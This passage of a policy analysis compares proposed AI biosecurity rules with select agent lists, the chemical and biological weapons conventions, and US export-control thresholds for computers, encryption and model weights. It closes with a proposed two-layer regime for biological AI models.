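The largest difference is that anyone can copy software at almost no cost. Engineered organisms can spread too, and APHIS reconsidered its rules in 2007 partly because modified genes had turned up in ordinary crops several times. But growing a crop takes land and time, and developers usually move from the laboratory to a greenhouse, then small field trials, then full-scale planting. Regulators can intervene at each stage and can often find and destroy plants that should not be there. Once an AI laboratory publishes a model's weights, people around the world can download them within hours.

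A system like the APHIS petition, in which a product stays confined until the agency decides, could work for AI only if developers kept their models' weights private during the review. If a developer planned to publish the weights afterwards, regulators would have to make the right decision before release, with much less evidence than a field trial provides.

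## Pathogen and chemical weapons rules: lists and general prohibitions

Laws on pathogens and chemical weapons define what is dangerous in two main ways. A list names particular organisms or chemicals and attaches duties to them. A general test covers anything held for a forbidden purpose, or any work likely to have a forbidden result. The US rules on dangerous pathogens use a list, the Biological Weapons Convention uses a general test, and the Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two.

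### What being listed triggers

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the US government considers a potentially severe threat to public health or agriculture. Congress required the current controls on them in a 2002 law passed after the 2001 anthrax letters. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and APHIS, the agency that regulates engineered crops, run these controls together. In August 2026, the public-health lists in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* had 44 entries, and the Department of Agriculture keeps further lists for animals and plants.

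The rules apply to private companies as well as federally funded laboratories. Unless an exemption applies, nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a registration certificate. Each certificate lasts up to three years and covers one location, named agents and particular activities. Everyone with access needs government approval after a security check by the Attorney General. The laboratory must also appoint an official responsible for compliance, write a security plan and inspect its own storage every year.

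Thirteen of the 44 entries belong to Tier 1, which has stricter rules. Laboratories that hold these agents must assess each worker's suitability before granting access, continue monitoring it afterwards, and have at least three physical security barriers. Anyone with unescorted access to smallpox needs a Top Secret clearance.

The list covers the named organisms, genetically modified versions of them, and genetic material that can produce a listed virus. A laboratory can apply to have a weakened strain excluded, but the rules apply again if anyone restores the strain's ability to cause disease.

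### Quantity limits for toxins

Small amounts of some toxins are exempt from registration. The limits run from 1 milligram to 10 grams, depending on the toxin, and apply to the total that one lead scientist, doctor, manufacturer or distributor controls at any time. For example, if the limit were 500 milligrams, a scientist holding 400 milligrams would not have to register, but would need a certificate before accepting another 150.

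Even below the limit, anyone who transfers an exempt toxin must record the recipient's identity and claimed legitimate need, and must report suspicious activity. Officials can inspect those records without notice. In AI law, a developer just below a compute threshold usually has no duties at all.

The rules set no such limits for bacteria and viruses, presumably because a small sample can be grown into a large one. AI models are similar in this respect.

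### How the list changes

The law requires officials to review the list every two years, but revisions can take much longer. The latest began with a public notice in 2020, followed by a proposal in January 2024 and a final rule that December. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, the revision took effect on 16 January 2025 and removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella* bacteria. It also moved Nipah virus into Tier 1 and doubled the exempt amount of one toxin.

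APHIS explains that reviewers considered whether treatments were available and whether listing an agent would hinder research on the disease it causes. The CDC left its other proposed changes, including amendments on registration, for a separate rule. As of August 2026, the registration section had not changed since 2017.

Officials added the virus behind the 2003 SARS epidemic to the list only in October 2012 (CDC, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, 2012). They acted faster in November 2021, adding certain deliberately made hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses about two years after Covid-19 appeared. That entry defines viruses by how they are made, so a list can include organisms that do not yet exist.

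A list that also covers modified versions of the pathogens on it still has to describe the danger in advance. A newly designed pathogen that was not a modified version of a listed one would fall outside the rules, however harmful it was. Screening DNA orders against a list of known sequences has the same weakness.

The advantage of a list is that people can tell whether it applies to them. Laboratories and inspectors can both check the contents of a freezer against the entries. That certainty matters when a laboratory can lose its registration for a breach, because a vaguer rule would punish scientists for failing to foresee what officials later considered dangerous.

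There is little evidence on how much the rules burden research. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported a forecast, published with the original rules, that more than 1,500 institutions would each pay between $23,400 and $730,400 to implement them in the following year. These estimates cover compliance costs and leave out research that scientists dropped to avoid working under the rules.

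### From a list of pathogens to a test of consequences

In July 2026 the U.S. government replaced earlier policies on funding risky research, which Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes as built around a limited list of pathogens. The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It leaves the select agent rules unchanged.

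The new policy applies to research on any biological agent. The government will not fund work that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. Work that could potentially have such a result needs a review by an independent federal board, which must find that it does not fall under the ban. "Potentially" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

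The policy therefore still contains a list, but of outcomes instead of organisms. This covers new pathogens but requires much more judgement. According to Mondaq, institutions must now evaluate all their life-science research, including work that nobody suspects of being dangerous. With a list of organisms, a group studying baker's yeast only had to check the entries, but now its lead scientist must judge the possible results and sign a statement before applying for federal money. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that report no concern.

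The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its members have an obvious interest in continued funding. Epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch's doubts carry more weight because he has long wanted stricter controls. In a report summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he said that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The agencies' guidance, due in mid-November, was supposed to narrow that range.

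The policy mostly exempts work done only on a computer. A scientist may use federal money to design a new biological agent with an AI model, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. A proposal to make the agent would fall under the policy. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments in AI. A test of consequences could in principle cover models, but the government chose to apply this one mostly to physical work.

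### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. The definition covers all such chemicals, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production".

By itself, that definition would classify many ordinary industrial products as weapons. The treaty avoids this by allowing people to make and hold toxic chemicals for industry, farming, medicine, research and a few other purposes, as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. The same drum of chemicals can therefore be lawful in a dye factory but a chemical weapon if someone keeps it for an attack. The treaty also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

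A test of purpose does little to show inspectors where to look, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The treaty text published by the Alva Myrdal Centre describes the listed chemicals as "identified for the application of verification measures". According to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the CWC, the selection reflects how toxic a chemical is, whether armies have used it and how useful it is commercially. The schedules include both individual chemicals and whole families of them.

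Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large amounts. A government must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and a site becomes open to routine inspection when its declarable production exceeds 200 tonnes. Suppose three single-plant sites make 20, 150 and 250 tonnes of the same chemical in a year. The government must declare the second and third, and only the third is open to routine inspection. The general ban still applies to the first site if its owner intends the 20 tonnes for weapons.

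Some plants that make only unlisted organic chemicals can also be inspected if they produce enough of them. This part of the treaty most resembles a compute threshold, because it covers plants for what they might be able to make. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that member states can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and that inspectors can investigate an alleged attack. These powers let officials act on the general ban when the schedules have missed something.

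### A nerve agent missing from the schedules

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. The Soviet Union had developed the Novichok agents before the treaty came into force, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, but the schedules did not include them.

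The attack was still illegal, because poisoning a man is not a purpose the treaty permits. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, could investigate and confirm which agent the attackers had used. But governments had no duty to declare these agents as scheduled chemicals, and routine inspections were not designed to look for them.

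OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to Schedule 1, the strictest of the treaty's three schedules, on 16 October 2018. Russia objected at first, then agreed after other states accepted its own proposal to add further chemicals. Members approved both proposals on 27 November 2019, the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect. According to Costanzi Research, the new entries became subject to declaration and verification on 7 June 2020. That was 27 months after the attack. Alastair Hay, a toxicologist who was at the meeting, said the OPCW "can now keep tabs on these chemicals", according to The Wire.

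An earlier listing might not have prevented the attack, because a government willing to break the ban could also hide its stock from inspectors. But listing a chemical makes a breach easier to prove. Accusers then only need to show that a government failed to declare its stock, instead of having to show what somebody intended to do with it.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Like the general ban in the chemical treaty, this covers agents that nobody has made yet. The convention has no schedules and no inspectorate.

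The treaty has done little to reveal violations. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a very large secret weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged only in 1992. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Negotiators worked on an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets.

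The objection about cheats has some merit. Declaration thresholds in tonnes work for chemicals because producing a militarily useful stock usually requires a large plant. A biological weapons programme can be small, and it uses equipment that vaccine makers and universities also own. Still, without routine checks, other governments have to rely on intelligence and voluntary openness.

Member states are trying again through a working group whose seven topics include compliance and verification. The group is due to report to a review conference in 2027. It had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The group had made progress on a way to review new science, but states still disagreed deeply about controls on sharing biological materials and technology.

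### A two-layer rule for AI

None of the AI laws and bills described so far combines a duty on every developer with detailed checks for listed kinds of model. The EU AI Act comes closest, because officials can designate a model below its compute threshold, but only if the model is general-purpose. A law modelled on the chemical treaty would drop that condition, and its broad duty would apply to a chatbot, a protein model and an agent that uses both, whatever their size.

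The treaty's test of purpose would need changing for AI models. It works for chemicals because the person who holds them usually decides how to use them. An AI developer's purpose is almost always legitimate, and the danger comes from what other people do with the model, so a law that only banned building models for biological weapons would apply to hardly anyone. The broad duty would have to depend on what a developer knows. For example, developers might have to write down whether a model could help someone cause serious biological harm, report good evidence that it does, and answer a regulator's questions.

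That could require little work. If a written assessment took two working days, covering all 1,107 biological tools in the largest count would take about 2,200 working days, or roughly ten people working for a year. General-purpose models would add to the total, though the largest developers already publish much longer assessments.

Detailed duties, such as independent tests before release, protection of the weights and checks on users, would apply only to listed models. The list could include general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, models trained on the most sensitive tiers of virus data, and any model that tests show can do a specified dangerous task. It could also include combinations, such as an agent sold with a particular class of design tool. The table applies this design to four hypothetical developers.

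| Developer and model | Under the broad duty | Under the list |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a small model for drafting contracts | Short written assessment | No further checks |
| University with a protein model trained on public sequences | Short written assessment, and a report if evidence of danger appears | No further checks, unless a test shows a listed ability |
| Laboratory that retrains an open DNA model on restricted virus data | New assessment of the changed model | Tests, protection of the weights and checks on users |
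| Large company with a chatbot above 10^26 operations | Full assessment | Tests, protection of the weights and checks on users |

The third case is based on the select agent rule on weakened strains. A developer that left hazardous data out of a model could get lighter treatment. If someone retrained the model to restore the missing ability, the full duties would apply to them, even if the retraining used very little compute. The EU and California rules would probably not cover a laboratory that retrained a model this way.

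The broad layer could easily become too vague. The reaction to the July 2026 research policy suggests that scientists worry when a general test carries severe penalties, in that case up to five years without federal life-science funding. A two-layer law could reduce this problem by punishing only developers who ignored or concealed evidence, not those who made honest mistakes about an unlisted model. That would weaken the duty somewhat, but the duty's main use would be to give officials information and a legal basis for asking about models the list had missed.

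The law would also need a way to enforce its general ban. The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody the power to check compliance, so violations can go undetected. A regulator should therefore be able to test an unlisted model when there is specific evidence that it is dangerous, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections. This would work well for a model on a company's servers, but less well for one whose weights were already public.

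Most of all, the list would have to change faster than the older ones have. The first update to the chemical schedules took effect more than two years after the attack that prompted it, but scientists retrained the DNA model Evo within weeks of its release. The law could let an agency list a type of model immediately, with the entry lapsing after six months unless officials justified it after public comment. Using that power often would make the law less predictable for developers, but without it, the detailed checks might apply mainly to models that users had already replaced.

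## Export controls: what happens when numerical thresholds age

The chemical weapons schedules went 22 years without a change, but limits on computing technology become outdated much faster. US export controls give the longest record of officials trying to keep such limits current. The Commerce Department requires licences to export certain dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to particular countries. It coordinates many of these controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of about 40 states that agrees by consensus which goods to control. At different times the controls have depended on a computer's speed, the length of an encryption key, what software does, and the compute used to train an AI model.

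### Supercomputers that turned into laptops

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of powerful computers because they can help design weapons, including by simulating nuclear explosions. It measured their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, describes rules that took effect in January 1996 and sorted countries into four tiers by risk. For third-tier countries, such as China and Russia, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers, and computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more to buyers with military or weapons connections.

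Three and a half years later, ordinary consumer products were about to exceed the military limit. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (1999), Podesta said that by the autumn a laptop costing a few thousand dollars would run at more than 2,000 MTOPS. Commerce Secretary William Daley showed reporters a PlayStation that would also come under the controls unless the limits rose. The Clinton administration raised the limits that day, and the Clinton and Bush administrations raised them four more times in the next two and a half years.

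| Date of change | Limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions and a nearly thousandfold increase since 1993. By 2000 officials no longer expected a limit to last. According to the White House (2000), the review behind that February's increase was meant to produce a policy that would remain effective for at least six months. The limit was raised again in August.

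Slower computers remained as useful for weapons work as before. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told the 1999 briefing that engineers had designed the Stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100-MTOPS machine, and that smaller machines "just work longer". The administration argued that it could not control goods that companies sold by the hundred thousand every month, so it should concentrate on the few it could. That is a sound reason to drop an unenforceable licence. But a limit that officials keep raising for this reason only marks what the government can still control, and is a poor guide to what is dangerous. A biological-risk law would have the same defect if officials raised its compute threshold whenever models above it became common.

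### How officials chose the limits

GAO repeatedly found weak evidence behind the limits. The 1996 limits relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that those of 7,000 soon would be. GAO found no empirical analysis behind these conclusions. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, given the study's findings. GAO's own inquiries suggested that countries like China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions.

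In a 1997 defence law, Congress required the president to justify each increase in the threshold with a report on foreign availability, all potential military uses of the newly freed computers, and the effect on national security. But the August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). The report behind the 2002 increase listed ten companies expected to sell computers of about 190,000 MTOPS soon, but when GAO contacted them, only one was making such a machine. The administration had relied on information from the computer industry, and a letter from an industry coalition had prompted the review. Defense officials told GAO that the market and the administration's view of what it could control had determined the new limit.

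Waiting for better evidence would probably have done little harm. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. The increase took effect anyway. A federal judge later struck down the Department of Agriculture's crop rule because it was poorly explained, but the computer limits stood because Congress did not overturn them.

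The State Department defended the 2002 increase on different grounds, arguing that controls on powerful computers no longer worked because buyers could link many small machines into a cluster. GAO had itself called the system ineffective for this reason in 2000, when clusters of readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS and the limit was 28,000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised the limit to 85,000, also in response to clustering. Experts disagreed about how well a cluster could replace a single powerful machine. Clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that they did not provide comparable capabilities. Even so, a limit on single machines left a gap much like the one AI agents leave in rules on single models, because a combination can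 exceed the threshold even when each part is below it.

### Replacing the measure

MTOPS was also a poor measure of what a computer could do. It depended heavily on a chip's clock speed, ignored how quickly data moved through the machine, and overstated the performance of cheap mass-market chips. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2003), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, put most new desktop computers of 2001 at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. They found no consensus on a better measure. Congress had also written MTOPS into law, and the Commerce Department told the auditors in 2002 that it could not replace the measure without a change in statute.

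The replacement came in April 2006, about seven years after people began suggesting alternatives. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance. It counts only high-precision arithmetic, the kind used in scientific simulations, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, or by 0.3 for other processors. The new limit was 0.75, which a non-vector machine reached at 2.5 trillion operations per second (0.3 × 2.5) and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. The weights came from comparing how the two kinds of machine performed on real applications, so the measure was closer to what worried the government.

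Even with a better measure, the threshold became outdated, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* raised it again in 2016. Old figures also remained elsewhere in the regulations. In 2006 the bureau acknowledged that it had "repeatedly overlooked" a figure of 500 MTOPS in its licensing procedures while raising the main limit. Another control began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of an Intel 386, a 1980s chip. The bureau converted that figure to the new unit and kept it.

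Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers who regulate AI to be able to replace the metric as well as update the number, and the experience with MTOPS supports this. It also suggests writing each figure in only one place, so that officials cannot update a threshold but forget to update the rules that refer to it.

### Encryption: giving up on the number

Encryption scrambles data with a secret key. Each bit added to the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. For much of the 1990s, US rules let companies freely export most mass-market encryption only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits.

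A computer that tests a billion keys a second can try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes and every 56-bit key in a little over two years. A machine a thousand times faster needs 20 hours for the 56-bit keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a purpose-built machine to find a 56-bit key in less than three days. Faster hardware had made the exportable products too weak to protect their buyers, although the products had not changed.

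Officials began by making exceptions. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) let companies export certain encryption products, with keys of any length, to banks in specified countries. In January 2000 the government largely abandoned key length as a trigger for controls. Companies could export encryption of any key length to non-government buyers in almost every country after a technical review, according to the bureau's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000). That October the United States eased controls on exports to EU member states and eight other countries. Wassenaar members later removed the key-length limits on mass-market products, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002).

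Some controls remained. Foreign governments could buy retail products more easily than specialised ones, and encryption was still subject to registration and review requirements when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed new rules on hacking tools. The government had replaced a numerical threshold with checks on the product and the buyer. These checks do not go out of date when chips improve, but they need staff and criteria. Managed access to biological models depends on similar checks, but reviewing the product is harder. An encryption reviewer can calculate how many keys an attacker must try, while a biology reviewer has no equivalent calculation for what a protein model might help someone make.

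### Intrusion software: a definition without a number

In 2013 Wassenaar members agreed to control some hacking tools according to what the tools did. They defined "intrusion software", broadly, as software that evades or defeats a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run. The controls covered products for creating and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

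Defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers. Some security products hook into a computer system and modify its code, and researchers write small programs that exploit a flaw to prove that it exists. Symantec, FireEye and other security companies said the definition covered legitimate products, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. The control on development technology would also have covered researchers' proofs and the tools they use to find flaws automatically. The Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. These raised substantial concerns about the effect on research and on responses to attacks, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022). The department withdrew the proposal.

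Wassenaar members narrowed the controls in December 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes three significant changes:

- The text on hardware and software now referred to "command and control", to aim it more precisely at tools that people can use maliciously.
- The control on development technology no longer applied when people exchanged it to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.
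- The software control no longer applied to products that only provide basic updates and upgrades.

The United States adopted these changes in 2021, eight years after the original agreement. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* calls the controls complex and notes that the government had to publish extensive answers to common questions. The trouble came from the breadth of the definition, which, unlike the MTOPS and key-length thresholds, did not need revising as computers became faster.

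A capability trigger for biological models would probably have the same strength and weakness. A model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape antibodies is useful to a vaccine designer for the same reason it might be useful to an attacker. Lawmakers could copy the 2017 approach and exempt particular activities, such as responding to an outbreak or warning DNA suppliers about a hazardous sequence. The exemption for disclosure would need tighter limits than in computing, because a vaccine or treatment takes much longer to develop than a software fix often does. Until one is available, a published warning might help an attacker more than a defender.

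### The 2025 rule on model weights

The United States briefly extended export controls to AI models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the change on 13 January 2025 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). With some exceptions, the rule required a licence to export advanced chips and the non-public weights of certain advanced models anywhere in the world, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). The threshold for models was 10^26 operations. Companies had until 15 May to comply, as Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains. Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule.

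The threshold was therefore withdrawn before it could age. Biden's executive order on AI had also been revoked in January, and both cases suggest that a change of president can remove a threshold long before technology makes it outdated.

The rule would have done little about biological models in any case. Evo 2, released the following month, fell outside it both because its weights were public and because its training compute was far below the threshold. Exempting public weights made sense for an export control, since a licence cannot stop people abroad from copying a file that is already on the internet. In a biological-risk law, the same exemption would reward the riskiest choice, because a developer could avoid the rule by making a dangerous model available to everyone.

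### Who can change a threshold, and how quickly

The process for changing the rules caused most of the delays in these cases. In July 1999 the Clinton administration could raise the computer limit for civilian buyers at once, but the law made it wait six months to raise the limit for military buyers. The laptops were due in shops before the six months ended. In May 2000 the House voted 415 to 8 to cut the wait from 180 days to 60 (Odessey, 2000, *House Passes Provision to Cut Computer Export Review to 60 Days*), and 60 days was the rule by 2006.

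The computer industry wanted more certainty, for example through limits tied to the fastest or most widely available computers. Hamre said the Defense Department had opposed automatic indexing because people needed to judge what each advance meant for national security. The department preferred a review every six months.

His objection applies well to AI. Suppose a law set its threshold at a tenth of the compute used for the largest training run so far. If that run grew from 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The law would no longer cover a model trained with 10^26 operations, even though the model's capabilities had not changed. Indexing suits a law meant to cover only the newest and largest models, but is a bad fit for one meant to cover dangerous models.

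The need for international agreement slows changes further. In 2002, the United States raised its computer limit to 190,000 MTOPS without waiting for agreement from the other Wassenaar members, whose limit remained at 28,000. American exporters gained an advantage, but State Department officials warned that the decision might make agreement on other controls harder. Rules on biological models and data would face the same trade-off, because a country that updates its rules quickly may end up with controls its partners do not share.

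The computer limits went up every time, because the pressure came from companies whose products exceeded them. Officials could only raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, which suits that kind of pressure but doesn't help when better methods make a smaller model dangerous.

### Would a threshold for biological models age in the same way?

The 8- to 10-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured in compute for biological sequence models was an average over six years, and was comparable to the growth for language models. Villalobos and Atanasov later used a larger dataset in *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage* and found rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021, followed by a notable slowdown. The modest rise in compute from xTrimoPGLM to Evo 2 fits that pattern. Neither finding covers 2026, so growth may have picked up again.

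If the slower pace has continued, a numerical threshold would stay useful for longer. If a regulator set one at ten times the compute of the largest existing biological model, new models would reach it in about 13 months at eightfold growth a year, but in nearly three years at the pace between xTrimoPGLM and Evo 2. Officials would have more time to review the threshold, and fewer university groups would be covered unexpectedly.

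Choosing a single compute threshold would still be awkward because, according to Epoch AI, the leading protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the leading specialised protein models, such as AlphaFold. A regulator could give the two kinds different weights, as the 2006 computer formula did for vector and other processors. But those weights were based on tests of performance on relevant work, and there is little comparable evidence on how dangerous different biological models are.

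Models can also become more capable quickly while compute grows slowly, because developers can use better data or start from a model that somebody else has trained. Epoch AI's *Expanding Our Analysis of Biological AI Models* found that 253 of 1,196 models released after September 2024, about one in five, were fine-tuned from an existing model. The most common starting point was the ESM-2 family, whose largest model was trained with less than 10^23 operations. A model built on it with a little extra training would probably fall below the lowest threshold in Biden's order, even if the law counted the original training run.

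This kind of ageing would be easy to miss. Computer companies complained loudly when the export limits began to cover laptops, because they stood to lose sales. The developer of a small biological model that had become dangerous would have no reason to complain that the law didn't cover it, and might not know the model was dangerous. A regulator would have to look for such models, for instance by testing a sample from below the threshold every year, and would need the power to lower the threshold or add another trigger if the tests found a problem.
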